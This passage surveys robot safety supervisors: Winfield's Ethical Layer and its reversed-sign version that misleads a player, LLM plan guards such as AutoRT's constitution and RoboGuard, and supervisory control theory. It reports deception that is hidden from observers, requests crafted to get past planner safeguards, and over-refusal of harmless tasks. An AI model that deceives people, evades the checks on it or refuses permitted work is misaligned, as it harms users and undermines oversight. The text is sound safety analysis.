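The researchers used the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as test rules: protect humans first, then obey them, then protect yourself. They ran four experiments with five trials each, and the blue robot followed the rules in all four:

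- With no order and nobody in danger, the layer redirected the robot from the dangerous place to the safe one.
- When the red robot ordered it to the dangerous place, it went. Under the preprint's rule, the order removed the robot's own safety from the total. All the options then scored the same, so the layer had no reason to intervene.
- When the red robot walked towards danger, the blue robot blocked its path, even though this brought the blue robot closer to the danger.
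- When the red robot ordered it to go elsewhere and then walked towards danger, the blue robot blocked its path first and carried out the order afterwards.

In the last experiment, the layer overrode both the primary controller and the human's order, and physically restrained the human for their own good. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a less paternalistic version. The robot calls out "danger!", and if the human answers "ok, understood", it reclassifies them from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and doesn't intervene. This lets a competent adult knowingly take a risk, but it also means two words can switch off the protection.

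The red robot was much easier to protect than a person would be. It walked at about 3 centimetres per second, compared with 8 for the blue robot. Its software also stopped it whenever something came within half a metre, whereas a person in a hurry would walk around a 60-centimetre robot.

### Changing one line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) used the same kind of layer in an experiment based on the shell game, a street swindle in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. They ask the reader to imagine Walter, a robot assistant whose X-ray vision lets it see the ball and warn the player about a wrong choice.

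Two buttons on the arena floor replaced the cups. The red robot played the human and started walking towards one of the buttons without knowing which was correct, though the blue robot knew. The blue robot's ethical layer evaluated five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It predicted the red robot's choice from the direction the red robot was walking, and assumed that the red robot would go wherever the blue one pointed.

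The layer scored each robot with the same formula as before, except that d was now the distance from the wrong button. A robot that ended up on the wrong button scored 0.08, and one that ended up far from it scored nearly 1. The layer enforced the action with the highest total if the highest and lowest totals differed by more than 0.2.

The three experiments differed only in the line of code that calculated the total.

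| Total used by the layer | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical: the player's score | The robot does nothing and the player wins | The robot points to the correct button, and the player switches and wins |
| Competitive: the robot's own score | The robot goes to the correct button and blocks the player | The robot goes to the correct button and the player loses |
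| Aggressive: the player's score with a minus sign | The robot points to the wrong button, and the player switches and loses | The robot does nothing and the player loses |

The minus sign reverses the ranking of the actions. The ethical robot selects an action that scores nearly 1 over one that scores 0.08. With the sign changed, those scores become nearly −1 and −0.08. The second is now higher, so the layer selects whichever action sends the player to the wrong button.

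The paper plots only three repetitions of each situation, but the argument hardly depends on the number of trials, since the result follows from the formula. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising". The experiments can't show how easily a robot could mislead a real person, because the researchers programmed the player to accept every suggestion.

### Why the same prediction can protect or harm

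The robot has to predict the same things to keep a player from losing as to make the player lose: which button the player is heading for, which outcome the player would dislike and how the player would respond to advice. Almost all of the software makes these predictions, and only the final score determines whether the robot uses them to help or to harm. Vanderelst and Winfield expect the problem to grow as robots get better at understanding people's weaknesses, preferences and emotions.

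The aggressive robot never touched or blocked the player. It did harm only by giving advice, which it did by pointing. When the player was already making a mistake, an observer would see the robot standing still, as it might with no Ethical Layer. An investigator would need a record of the scores behind each decision to discover the sabotage.

The researchers identify three ways someone could corrupt such a layer. A manufacturer could hide self-serving behaviour in it, much as Volkswagen hid its diesel emissions. A user or support engineer could choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Most seriously, a hacker could change the ethical settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn the cars into weapons. The researchers conclude that, even with strong governance, these risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots.

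Winfield had drawn a different conclusion from the same experiments in 2016, when he wrote in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* that the benefits of ethical robots "far outweigh the risks". In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he wrote that he was no longer sure. He changed his mind because he had analysed the risks more fully, not because of new results. Vanderelst and Winfield also changed their position on adjustable ethics. In their 2016 preprint on the architecture, they counted it as an advantage that different users could have different settings, but their 2018 paper recommends having no user settings.

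### Which supervisors the warning applies to

Critics have argued that the robots in these experiments aren't ethical, only a little safer than usual. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues answer that the designers' intention to care for people makes such a robot ethical. Whoever is right, the danger depends on what a corrupted supervisor can make the robot do. One way to compare supervisors is to reverse the rule in each.

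A reversed Collision Monitor would stop a warehouse robot in an empty aisle and let it drive on when a worker stepped in front of it. It could block an aisle and remove a layer of protection, but it couldn't steer the robot towards anyone, and the primary controller would still be designed to avoid people. A Simplex switch with a reversed rule would be similarly limited, because it can only hand control to one of two controllers, neither of which is designed to cause harm.

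A filter could do more damage if someone reversed the sign of its safety function h. In the earlier example, the filter kept a robot half a metre from a wall by limiting its speed towards the wall to d − 0.5. With the sign reversed, it would require a speed of at least d − 0.5. From two metres away, it would drive the robot towards the wall at 1.5 metres per second or more. If the robot got within half a metre, the filter would keep it there. Nobody would call this filter an ethical agent, but it has the same weakness as the Ethical Layer because it can select from a range of commands.

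Arkin's governor can both veto attacks and choose how they are carried out. If someone reversed its constraints, it would approve unlawful attacks and veto lawful ones, but only among those the primary controller proposed. Reversing its treatment of collateral damage would make it search for the weapon and release position that did the most harm to bystanders.

The 2018 warning is therefore convincing for supervisors that rank many possible actions and can impose the winner, but much less so for those that can only brake or switch to a fixed fallback controller. *Humanitarian Algorithms* criticises the governor for producing no attacks of its own, but by this reasoning that limit seems to be an advantage.

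Vanderelst and Winfield also claim that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" to hackers, because a small number of rules governs everything they do. This seems too strong. An ordinary navigation program also ranks possible paths, and Nav2's planner penalises those that pass close to obstacles. A hacker who could rewrite the Ethical Layer might well be able to reverse those penalties instead, so leaving out the layer wouldn't make the robot secure. The layer does add a model of how people respond, which makes deception possible. A short rule is easier for a hacker to find, but it is also easier for an inspector to check.

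### Limiting the layer, protecting it and watching over it

The most direct remedy is to give the layer less authority. Robohub's *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* outlines a safety version of Winfield's design in which the layer only blocks unsafe actions and the ordinary controller chooses from the remaining actions.

This restriction can be weaker than it looks. In the example of the person near the hole, the robot has four possible moves, so a supervisor that vetoes three of them has in effect commanded the fourth. The restriction only limits the supervisor if the robot has at least one action that the supervisor can't forbid, such as standing still. But standing still would let the person fall into the hole, so the limit that prevents a corrupted layer from causing a collision also prevents a sound one from carrying out a rescue. This matters little for a warehouse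 robot but more for a care robot, whose job may include preventing falls.

Another option is to limit the layer to speech and gestures. Arkin later adapted his governor to a robot that monitors conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. As Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe it, the robot speaks and gestures when, for instance, the patient yells or the adviser recommends a medicine that caused a reaction before. This rules out physical force, but the robot could still do the kind of harm the aggressive robot did by pointing, especially if the patient has learned to trust it.

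Security measures are meant to keep intruders out without changing the ethical layer's powers. Vanderelst and Winfield consider hard-coding the rules, encrypting them and having the robot authenticate them with a secure server. They doubt that encryption or authentication would stop a determined hacker, who could steal the keys. None of these measures would stop a dishonest manufacturer either, because it already holds the keys.

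An authentication server would also concentrate control. In the 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield suggested that a robot should shut down if authentication failed. In the 2018 version, the robot keeps running without its ethical rules. One server failure could therefore stop every robot that relied on the server, or leave them all running without the ethical layer. The server's operator could cause either result deliberately.

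Mathematical proof can help with part of the problem. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied formal verification to the decisions of this kind of layer. If someone inserted a minus sign in the layer's code, a proof that it always picks the option least dangerous to the human would fail. But the proof protects people only if somebody checks that the robot is still running the verified version.

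Winfield, Michael and colleagues put more emphasis on human governance. They want a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society to examine the rules before anyone uses the robot. The robot would log every ethical decision in something like an aircraft's flight recorder. Reviewers would check all of those decisions during a probationary period, then investigate only accidents and near misses. The proposal addresses hidden manufacturer rules better than encryption does, because it brings in people who don't work for the manufacturer. It would do little against a hacker who changed the rules after the probationary period. The machines it was meant for also didn't exist yet. The researchers knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots and none in real-world use.

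More recent designs try to make the reasoning easier to examine. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes one called GRACE, which separates reasoning about obligations from the pursuit of the robot's goals so that people can inspect and contest that reasoning. The paper itself proposes evaluating a robot's behaviour over time, not one action at a time. It keeps a running total of departures from acceptable behaviour, called "mechanical guilt", which an auditor can read while the robot is operating. This could expose a robot that does a little harm in each of a thousand decisions. But if someone had reversed the definition of acceptable behaviour, the total would stay low while the robot misled people. To catch that, an outside party would have to keep a copy of the original rules and calculate the total independently.

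## Language models that check a robot's plans

Vanderelst and Winfield's Ethical Layer evaluated every action only by the distance from a place that the researchers had marked as dangerous. Nobody marks the dangers in a home, and many of them aren't places. Suppose someone tells a household robot to put the soup on to heat and then fetch a pair of glasses from the bedroom. The robot could do this without bumping into anyone, and a supervisor that checks only distances and speeds would approve every movement, even though the robot would be leaving a hot stove unattended.

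*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for the common-sense rules that prevent this kind of harm, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. No engineer could list all these rules, and they depend on context. Picking up a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for one clearing a dinner table.

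Many newer robots take instructions through a large language model, which learns from text and can turn a vague request into a list of steps, or through a vision-language model, which also interprets images. These models can produce plans that no engineer foresaw, so the supervisor has to understand the request and the scene well enough to judge the plans. Researchers have tried writing rules into the model's instructions, adding a separate guard that checks the plan, and surrounding the robot's skills with software that still monitors the robot after it starts.

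### A constitution for a fleet of office robots

Google DeepMind's "robot constitution" is a list of rules in a language model's prompt, the text the model responds to. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) used one to run robots that collected training data in four office buildings. Over seven months, 53 robots attempted tasks 77,000 times, with one person supervising three to five mobile robots at a time.

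When a robot reaches a table or counter, a vision-language model describes the scene and names five objects in it. A language model with the constitution in its prompt then proposes tasks. It reviews the list, again with the constitution, and either assigns each task to a human teleoperator, a scripted program or a learned controller, or rejects it and gives a reason. The robot attempts one of the accepted tasks, chosen at random.

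Some of the rules adapt Asimov's laws. Others discourage tasks that involve people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment, and others state physical limits, such as the robot having only one arm. The constitution also has a slot for a human command, such as the soup request. If the stove is electric, the model should reject that request at the outset because of the rule on electrical equipment, which would avoid the fire risk but leave the soup unmade.

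Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes and judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible for the robot. The review step rejected 17 of the 31, and human teleoperators turned down the other 14. The review also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, or about one in eight. Among the tasks that passed review, 93 per cent were acceptable, up from 88 per cent before it. They consider rejecting too many tasks better than rejecting too few, which is reasonable for a robot gathering data but less so for one that somebody relies on for meals.

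To measure what the rules contributed, the team set up five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. The model produced 9 acceptable proposals out of 50 without rules, and 35 out of 50 with the constitution in the proposal step. Using the constitution in the review step as well left 30 tasks, of which 25 were acceptable, but the review had rejected ten good tasks along with ten bad ones. Ahn and colleagues warn that a prompt cannot guarantee that the model will obey the rules, and they kept conventional robot safety controls underneath it.

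### Rules drawn from photographs, and tests drawn from injuries

A handwritten constitution covers only the dangers its author thought of, so Sermanet and colleagues had models write the rules instead. One model takes a photograph of a home or office and suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and another edits the picture. A model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. In a further step, a model looks for situations in which a rule gives the wrong answer and amends the rule. For instance, Asimov's ban on injuring humans would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version tells the robot to minimise harm.

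The team tested 339 constitutions on a benchmark called ASIMOV, which includes questions based on injury reports from US hospitals. A model's score is how often its judgement of an instruction agrees with people's. Gemini 1.5 Pro, since replaced by newer models, agreed 83.6 per cent of the time without a constitution and 87.7 per cent with the one that had the best overall score. This small gain is uncertain because the model answered a vaguer question when it had no constitution. A two-line constitution reached 88.8 per cent.

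The long constitution helped much more when the researchers told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad, to imitate a corrupted model. Agreement fell to 33.6 per cent without a constitution but stayed at 80.9 per cent with the long one. A specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, leaves little room for the model's own values, so it offers some protection against the kind of reversal that turned the Ethical Layer against the player, provided nobody has tampered with the rules too.

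The best constitution slows down each decision because it is about 300,000 characters long and the model has to process all of it every time. One of about 12,500 characters did nearly as well, averaging 82.3 per cent over the normal and reversed tests, compared with 84.3 per cent for the longer one. The model also still refused some acceptable actions. In a live demonstration, it refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

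Sermanet and colleagues also gave Gemini an example very close to the soup problem, an instruction to leave a kitchen while the stove was on. The model identified a breach of its rule on fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first. This suggestion is more useful than AutoRT's blanket caution because the robot can still carry out the request with one change.

Newer models did well on written descriptions of danger and worse on tasks closer to a robot's work. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on a second version of ASIMOV. Given a written scene and four possible injuries, the three models picked the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best model scored 74 per cent at judging how an action would change the danger. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks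 was 40 percentage points lower on video than in text, and Claude's was 27 points lower.

In another test, each model received a picture and a physical limit, such as a maximum load, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Across the models, between 38.6 and 75 per cent of answers broke the limit. The models also had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented an accident in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of cases. That margin equals the full reaction time of the remote supervisor that failed to stop the delivery robot in the earlier braking example.

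These scores are from September 2025, and later models may do better. Benchmarks have also become stricter about what counts as a good answer. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 1,632 tasks with six possible responses: carry out the instruction, refuse, ask for clarification, carry it out under a constraint, recover from a problem alone, or call a person. A test that allows only "safe" or "unsafe" can't distinguish a robot that refuses to heat soup from one that heats it and waits by the stove.

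### A guard that turns rules into logic

In both of these designs, a language model makes the final decision on whether a plan follows the rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University that uses conventional software for that decision. RoboGuard uses a language model only to work out what the general rules mean in a particular place.

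Before the robot starts, its designer gives the guard a few rules in plain English and a list of the robot's possible actions. While the robot works, the guard's language model receives an updated map of rooms, objects and people. It never sees the user's request. For each rule, it writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. If the robot had actions for operating a stove, a rule against fire hazards might become

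G( turn_on(stove) → ( ¬goto(bedroom) U turn_off(stove) ) )

G means "always", the arrow "if … then", ¬ "not" and U "until". The formula means that whenever the robot turns on the stove, it may not go to the bedroom until it has turned the stove off.

Ordinary software then converts the constraints into a finite-state machine, a chart of allowed situations and the actions that lead from one to another, and checks the plan against it step by step. "Turn on the stove" leads to a situation in which going to the bedroom is forbidden, so the plan to fetch the glasses fails at its second step. A plan that turned the stove off before going to the bedroom would pass. The paper describes this stage as preserving as much of the user's plan as safety allows, but the algorithm it gives is cruder and returns either the whole plan or only the safety constraints. In this respect it is more like a Simplex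 switch than a filter.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that any plan that leaves this stage satisfies the constraints. They don't prove that the language model wrote the right constraints, and the failures in their tests came from its errors in writing them. The model sometimes missed constraints on the order of events, which the stove rule requires, or failed to recognise that a tool such as a hammer could also be a weapon.

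The tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. Each was tested with ten wordings in three settings, for 210 trials per type of request. The baseline was the same GPT-4o-based planner without RoboGuard, and it refused almost all harmful requests that users made plainly. With requests designed to get past the planner's safeguards, the robot accepted 92.3 per cent of unsafe plans without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. A real wheeled robot with RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests.

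The robot also completed all ten safe tasks, in simulation and in the real world. This is a good result, but tasks like counting chairs or finding somewhere to sit are an easy test of false refusals. A fairer test would include requests that only sound dangerous, such as fetching a kitchen knife for someone who is cooking.

Each check takes one query to the language model and about 4,330 tokens, or fragments of words. A query of that size often takes seconds, so the guard can check a plan but is too slow to respond to a sudden accident, such as a pan tipping over. Making the model answer without reasoning step by step would save time, but in the office tests it raised the share of unsafe plans that got through from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

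The guard repeats its check as the map changes. In one trial, the map showed no people at first, so the guard let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, the guard added a constraint that kept the robot from driving into them. But if a toddler wandered into the kitchen while the robot was in the bedroom, the map would stay the same, and so would the constraints.

### Software that keeps watching

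Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, want supervision to continue until the task is finished. They place a layer of software between the robot's planner and its skills, and every request to use a skill must go through it. Each skill comes with a description of the permissions it needs, its risk and how to undo it. To undo a grasp, for example, the robot lets go of the object and pulls back.

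In the soup example, the planner sends a request to use the stove. The layer first checks whether the robot has that skill and may use it in the current setting. It then compares the details of the request with written policies and can allow the request, modify it, refuse it or refer it to a person. In a home, a policy might require the owner's approval for anything hot. Once the robot starts, a monitoring program compares sensor readings with the policies. If something goes wrong, a recovery program can retry, undo the last step or hand over to a person. The layer logs each request, decision and intervention.

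This layer doesn't interpret the instruction. "Turn on the stove" and "go to the bedroom" reach it as separate requests, and it could allow both. It wouldn't detect the danger unless someone had written a policy connecting them. Its advantage comes later, for example if a kitchen sensor reports that the pan has boiled over.

The researchers tested the layer only in simulation, using an arm on a mobile base, and ran 1,000 trials for each method and task. They compared it with five alternatives, including their own versions of AutoRT's constitution and RoboGuard.

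| Supervisor | Forbidden actions blocked | Violations noticed during the task | Violations after which the robot carried on unsafely | Successful recoveries from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the start | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
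| Full layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The AutoRT and RoboGuard versions scored zero because the researchers built them without any monitoring after the start. The real AutoRT had human supervisors, and the real RoboGuard checks again whenever its map changes. The 61.3 per cent also largely reflects a choice by the researchers, who set the probability that the simulated watcher notices each violation. That probability averaged 60 per cent across the four settings they used. When they raised it to 100 per cent, the watcher noticed 96.4 per cent of violations and the robot never carried on unsafely. They say that a more sensitive watcher would raise more false alarms, but their comparison of sensitivities gives no figures for these.

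The layer was worst at detecting people who came too close, which it managed only 24.8 per cent of the time. It is designed to check for people in only one of its four settings, the one for shared spaces. If an installer picked the wrong setting, the robot would therefore not check for people at all.

None of the 493 permitted requests was refused. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the clear line between allowed and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect some false refusals in real use. The checks before each action took less than a millionth of a second because they only compare a request with stored permissions and limits. On a real robot, communication between programs would add roughly 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds per call, still much less time than querying a language model takes.

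If the layer crashes, the robot halts by default. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this can be dangerous when time matters. In the soup example, a halted robot couldn't turn off the stove.

RoboGuard and this layer also both work only if the planner outputs named actions. Some newer robots use a single network that turns camera images directly into continuous movement, so there is no "turn on the stove" step for a supervisor to block. Qin and colleagues suggest limiting the speed or workspace of such robots, but that brings back a supervisor that can check only distances and speeds.

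### When the planner and its checker are wrong together

RoboGuard's planner and guard both ran on GPT-4o. If that model fails to recognise that an object is dangerous when hot, the planner may have the robot pick it up and the guard may not write a constraint against doing so. The 2.3 per cent failure rate is weak evidence about this risk, because the plans in that test were unsafe because of users' requests, not because the planner had misjudged the scene, and the guard was shielded from those requests.

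AutoRT gives some evidence on shared errors because the same model proposed tasks and reviewed them against a constitution, a set of written rules. The review missed 2 of 36 bad tasks when the model was prompted to propose unsafe ones, 6 of 41 when the proposal step had no rules, and 5 of 15 when the proposal step already used the constitution. In the last case, the proposal step had removed the tasks that the model could easily recognise as bad, and the remaining bad tasks were harder for it to catch.

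The failure rates of a planner and its checker should not be multiplied as if they were independent, because the checker may be worse at catching that planner's mistakes than at catching dangerous plans in general. If a planner makes a dangerous mistake in 10 per cent of tasks and its checker misses 6 per cent of dangerous plans in general, multiplying the rates gives 0.6 per cent. But if the checker misses a third of this planner's mistakes, dangerous plans get past it in 3.3 per cent of tasks.

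Using a different company's model as the checker should help with mistakes peculiar to one model, but some mistakes are common to all of them. Jindal and colleagues showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 the same picture and asked where a simple clamp could grip an object without it swinging loose. All three gave unsafe answers. A second checker can also wrongly reject acceptable tasks. If the robot needed approval from two checkers and each wrongly rejected 12 per cent of acceptable tasks, as AutoRT's review did, the robot could lose up to 24 per cent of them.

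Formal checks are another remedy. Zheng and colleagues argue that foundation models should work as constrained assistants, with independent checks on their output wherever engineers can define correctness precisely. RoboGuard's second stage checks plans this way. It reliably catches a plan that breaks a constraint, but it can't detect a missing constraint. Zheng and colleagues also want the learned parts of a robot to report "unknown" when their evidence is weak, so that a supervisor can ask for help before acting on a guess.

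The most convincing protection is probably a check that uses different information. A temperature sensor on the stove doesn't rely on a judgment about what counts as a fire hazard, so it can't repeat a language model's misconception. However, it can't distinguish a pan of soup from a forgotten pan of oil, so it would supplement a language-model guard rather than replace it.

### One supplier's rules in many makers' robots

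Large models tend to be best at judging danger, but robots often need small models that respond quickly. GPT-5-mini's accuracy in identifying the most likely injury was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5's. A robot maker could therefore be tempted to rent a large guard model that runs in a supplier's data centre. If many makers chose the same supplier, one company's model would determine what thousands of different robots may do, even if it never sent them a command.

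Sermanet and colleagues see a benefit in shared rules because safety knowledge varies between models. A common constitution gives all of them the same minimum standard, including small models that lack the expertise. A supplier that learned of a new stove hazard could also correct the rules for every robot at once. However, a mistaken rule would spread just as quickly, and an outage at the supplier would be a common-cause failure.

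Some rules also have no single correct interpretation. In the live demonstration, Gemini flagged cutting an egg because its constitution forbade harming living things. The researchers don't count this as an error, since people disagree about such cases too. They reject a universal constitution and want people to review and edit the rules for each place. Factory operators may want robots to freeze when someone approaches, while a hospital needs robots that keep working around people.

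Ravichandran and colleagues let the robot's designer choose the rules, and in one test they dropped the privacy rule for a disaster-response robot that had to look for victims. Qin and colleagues keep their policies outside the planner so that safety officers can inspect and change them. In both arrangements, people near the robot decide how the rules are worded, even if another company supplies the model.

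An owner who writes a robot's rules has only partial control, because the robot's behaviour also depends on how the model interprets them. With Asimov's Three Laws as the constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's on 87.6 per cent of the injury questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's matched on 92.0 per cent. A supplier could change how a robot behaves by updating the model, without changing the owner's rules. An auditor therefore needs to know which version of the model made each decision. An owner needs the right to delay an update long enough to run old requests through the new version and check which answers change.

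## Several robots in one corridor: one central supervisor or many local ones

Two robots can each follow a safe plan and still meet head-on in a corridor too narrow for both. Something has to decide which goes first, either one program that oversees every robot or a small program on each. Control theory has an exact test for whether the small programs are enough.

The theory dates from 1987, when the electrical engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*. They showed how to construct a supervisor from a description of what a system can do and a description of what it is allowed to do. The corridor example below adapts a case of two users competing for one resource from their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*.

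### A supervisor that can only veto

The theory describes a system by its events, such as a robot entering a corridor, and the order in which they happen. It leaves out distance, speed and clock time. A finite sequence of events is called a history, and the set L contains every physically possible history.

A supervisor can forbid some events, which the theory calls controllable. It has no influence over uncontrollable events, such as a breakdown or a lost message. After each event, the supervisor updates its list of forbidden events. It cannot make anything happen, so its only override is a veto. That gives it less power than a Simplex switch, which can hand the motors to another controller.

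In the corridor example, each robot is away, waiting at the entrance or inside. It repeatedly requests the corridor, enters and leaves, in that order. Suppose the supervisor can forbid a robot to enter but cannot prevent a request or a departure. Two robots with three states each have nine joint states.

| | Robot 2 away | Robot 2 waiting | Robot 2 inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 away** | No veto | No veto | No veto |
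| **Robot 1 waiting** | No veto | No veto | Robot 1 may not enter |
| **Robot 1 inside** | No veto | Robot 2 may not enter | Forbidden state |

Each joint state has two possible next events, one per robot, which makes 18 in all. Two of these lead to the forbidden state, and the supervisor vetoes only those. When both robots are waiting, either may go first.

### Which rules a supervisor can enforce

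Let K be the set of acceptable histories, here all those in which the robots are never inside together. A supervisor can hold the robots to K only if no uncontrollable event can turn an acceptable history into an unacceptable one. In symbols, K is controllable if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events, and KΣᵤ contains every history made by adding one of them to the end of an acceptable history. The condition requires every such history that is physically possible (∩ L) to be acceptable too (⊆ K). The corridor rule meets the condition because a request or a departure never puts a second robot inside.

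The rule fails if robot 1 is an old cart that can roll in at any moment once it is waiting. It is then too dangerous to let the cart wait while robot 2 is inside. If the supervisor can at least stop the cart from requesting the corridor, it can act one event earlier, by forbidding that request while robot 2 is inside and forbidding robot 2 to enter while the cart is waiting or inside. A Simplex supervisor acts early for the same reason.

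If the supervisor also cannot forbid the cart to approach, it can rule out a collision only by never letting robot 2 enter. Robot 2 will then wait forever once it has requested the corridor. A supervisor is nonblocking if the robots can still finish their task from every state they can reach. Here, finishing means that both robots end up away. No supervisor for this cart can therefore be both safe and nonblocking.

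Even a nonblocking supervisor doesn't guarantee each robot a turn. Under the two vetoes in the table, robot 1 could repeatedly leave, request the corridor and enter again while robot 2 waited. The definition of nonblocking only requires that robot 2 could get in, so a designer who wants fair turns has to add a rule for them.

Closing the corridor to robot 2 would also prevent collisions, but the least restrictive supervisor forbids only what it must. Ramadge and Wonham proved that K always has a largest enforceable part when the supervisor observes every event, because the union of two enforceable sets of histories is also enforceable. In an audit, an investigator can trace each veto by a least restrictive supervisor to the danger it prevents, and a veto that prevents no danger is a mistake or somebody's added preference.

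### Ten robots and 59,049 joint states

With ten robots, the corridor has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, joint states, of which 6,144 are allowed. In 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of the allowed states, no robot is inside and each is either away or waiting. In the other 5,120, exactly one robot is inside, with ten choices for that robot and 2⁹ combinations for the other nine. With 20 robots there are about 3.5 billion joint states, too many to list and check one by one for a single corridor.

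This growth mostly affects how engineers compute the supervisor, so it is not a strong argument against central supervision. The finished corridor rule only has to store whether a robot is inside. *Model Predictive Supervisory Control for Hierarchical and Distributed UAS Traffic Management* (2026), a design for drone traffic, uses a method that replaces each group of identical drones with one template. The size of the supervisor and the computation needed to produce it then don't depend on the number of drones, as long as the rules treat identical drones alike.

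Ramadge and Wonham also showed that an algorithm can solve exclusion problems like this one without building the joint states, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of robots. This result holds only if the robots are independent apart from the exclusion rule. The survey reports that if robots share even one event, such as handing over a parcel, no polynomial-time method exists for the general problem. Rohloff and Lafortune (2005), in *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*, found that many supervision problems for interacting modules belong to a class for which nobody knows a fast general method.

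Engineers can also split a supervisor by rule, giving each rule its own small supervisor. An event can then occur only if none of them blocks it. In the survey's factory example, three machines share a buffer under four rules. A single supervisor for all four rules has 96 states and 302 transitions, while a few small ones, simple enough to draw by hand, have the same effect.

Small supervisors that work well alone can still block each other. If one makes robot 2 give way whenever robot 1 is waiting, and another makes robot 1 give way whenever robot 2 is waiting, two waiting robots will never enter the corridor. Somebody therefore has to check the supervisors together.

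### When a local supervisor lacks the information to veto

The supervisors in the factory all observe the same events. A fleet may instead have one supervisor on each robot, able to observe and veto only that robot's own events. Consider two histories:

- Robot 1 requests the corridor, then robot 2 does.
- Robot 1 requests the corridor, then robot 2 does, and then robot 1 enters.

Robot 2 may enter after the first history but not after the second. Its local supervisor observes only a single request by robot 2 in both, so it must make the same decision. If it allows entry, the robots could collide. If it vetoes entry, robot 2 will never use the corridor, even when it is empty.

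Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, studied this kind of problem, in which a rule covers the whole system but each supervisor has only a local view. The corridor rule lacks a property called co-observability. This property requires that, for every acceptable history s and every controllable event that would make s unacceptable, at least one supervisor with the power to veto the event also has enough information to do so. More exactly, the event must not be acceptable after any acceptable history that looks the same as s to that supervisor.

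Local supervisors can enforce exactly K if and only if K is both controllable and co-observable. For each dangerous event, only one supervisor that can block it needs to observe enough to know when to do so.

A central supervisor can lack information too. In another example from the survey, two vehicles travel along a track with four sections and must never be in the same section at once. No detector registers a vehicle passing from the first section to the second. Ramadge and Wonham compute a single supervisor for both vehicles. It keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the fourth section, which is longer than the rule would require if every crossing had a detector.

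### Repairing the corridor with a token

One fix is to send robot 2 the missing information. The robots share a token, a message that only one of them can hold at a time. A robot may enter the corridor only while it holds the token, and may pass the token on only when it is not inside. If robot 2 has the token, robot 1 cannot be inside. Robot 2's supervisor therefore needs to detect only when the token arrives and leaves, which makes the rule co-observable.

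Each local supervisor needs only five states, however many robots share the corridor: away with the token, away without it, waiting with it, waiting without it, and inside with it. Komenda and Masopust note in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that some decentralised problems have no solution unless the supervisors communicate. That communication may be as simple as passing a token.

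A slow network delays the robots but does not endanger them, because no robot may enter while the token is in transit. A dead battery is worse, because if the robot holding the token breaks down, the other nine cannot enter the corridor even if it is empty. Somebody could issue a replacement token, but if the first robot then restarts with the old one, there are two tokens and a collision becomes possible.

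The other repair is to change what each supervisor can veto instead of what it observes. Suppose each robot can lower barriers at the entrances once it is inside. Robot 1's supervisor can then veto robot 2's entry, and it always has the information it needs, because it observes its own robot going in and out. This makes the rule co-observable. In practice this repair is less safe than the token. The theory assumes that events happen one at a time, but two real robots could enter from opposite ends at the same moment, before either had lowered the barriers.

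### Questions that no algorithm can settle

If a rule fails the co-observability test, a designer might settle for any local supervisors that obey the rule and still let the robots finish their work. In general, no algorithm can determine whether such supervisors exist. In *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, Tripakis (2001) proved that an algorithm can answer a related question about observing a system when there is one observer, but not when there are two or more. He used this result to show that a decentralised control problem is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

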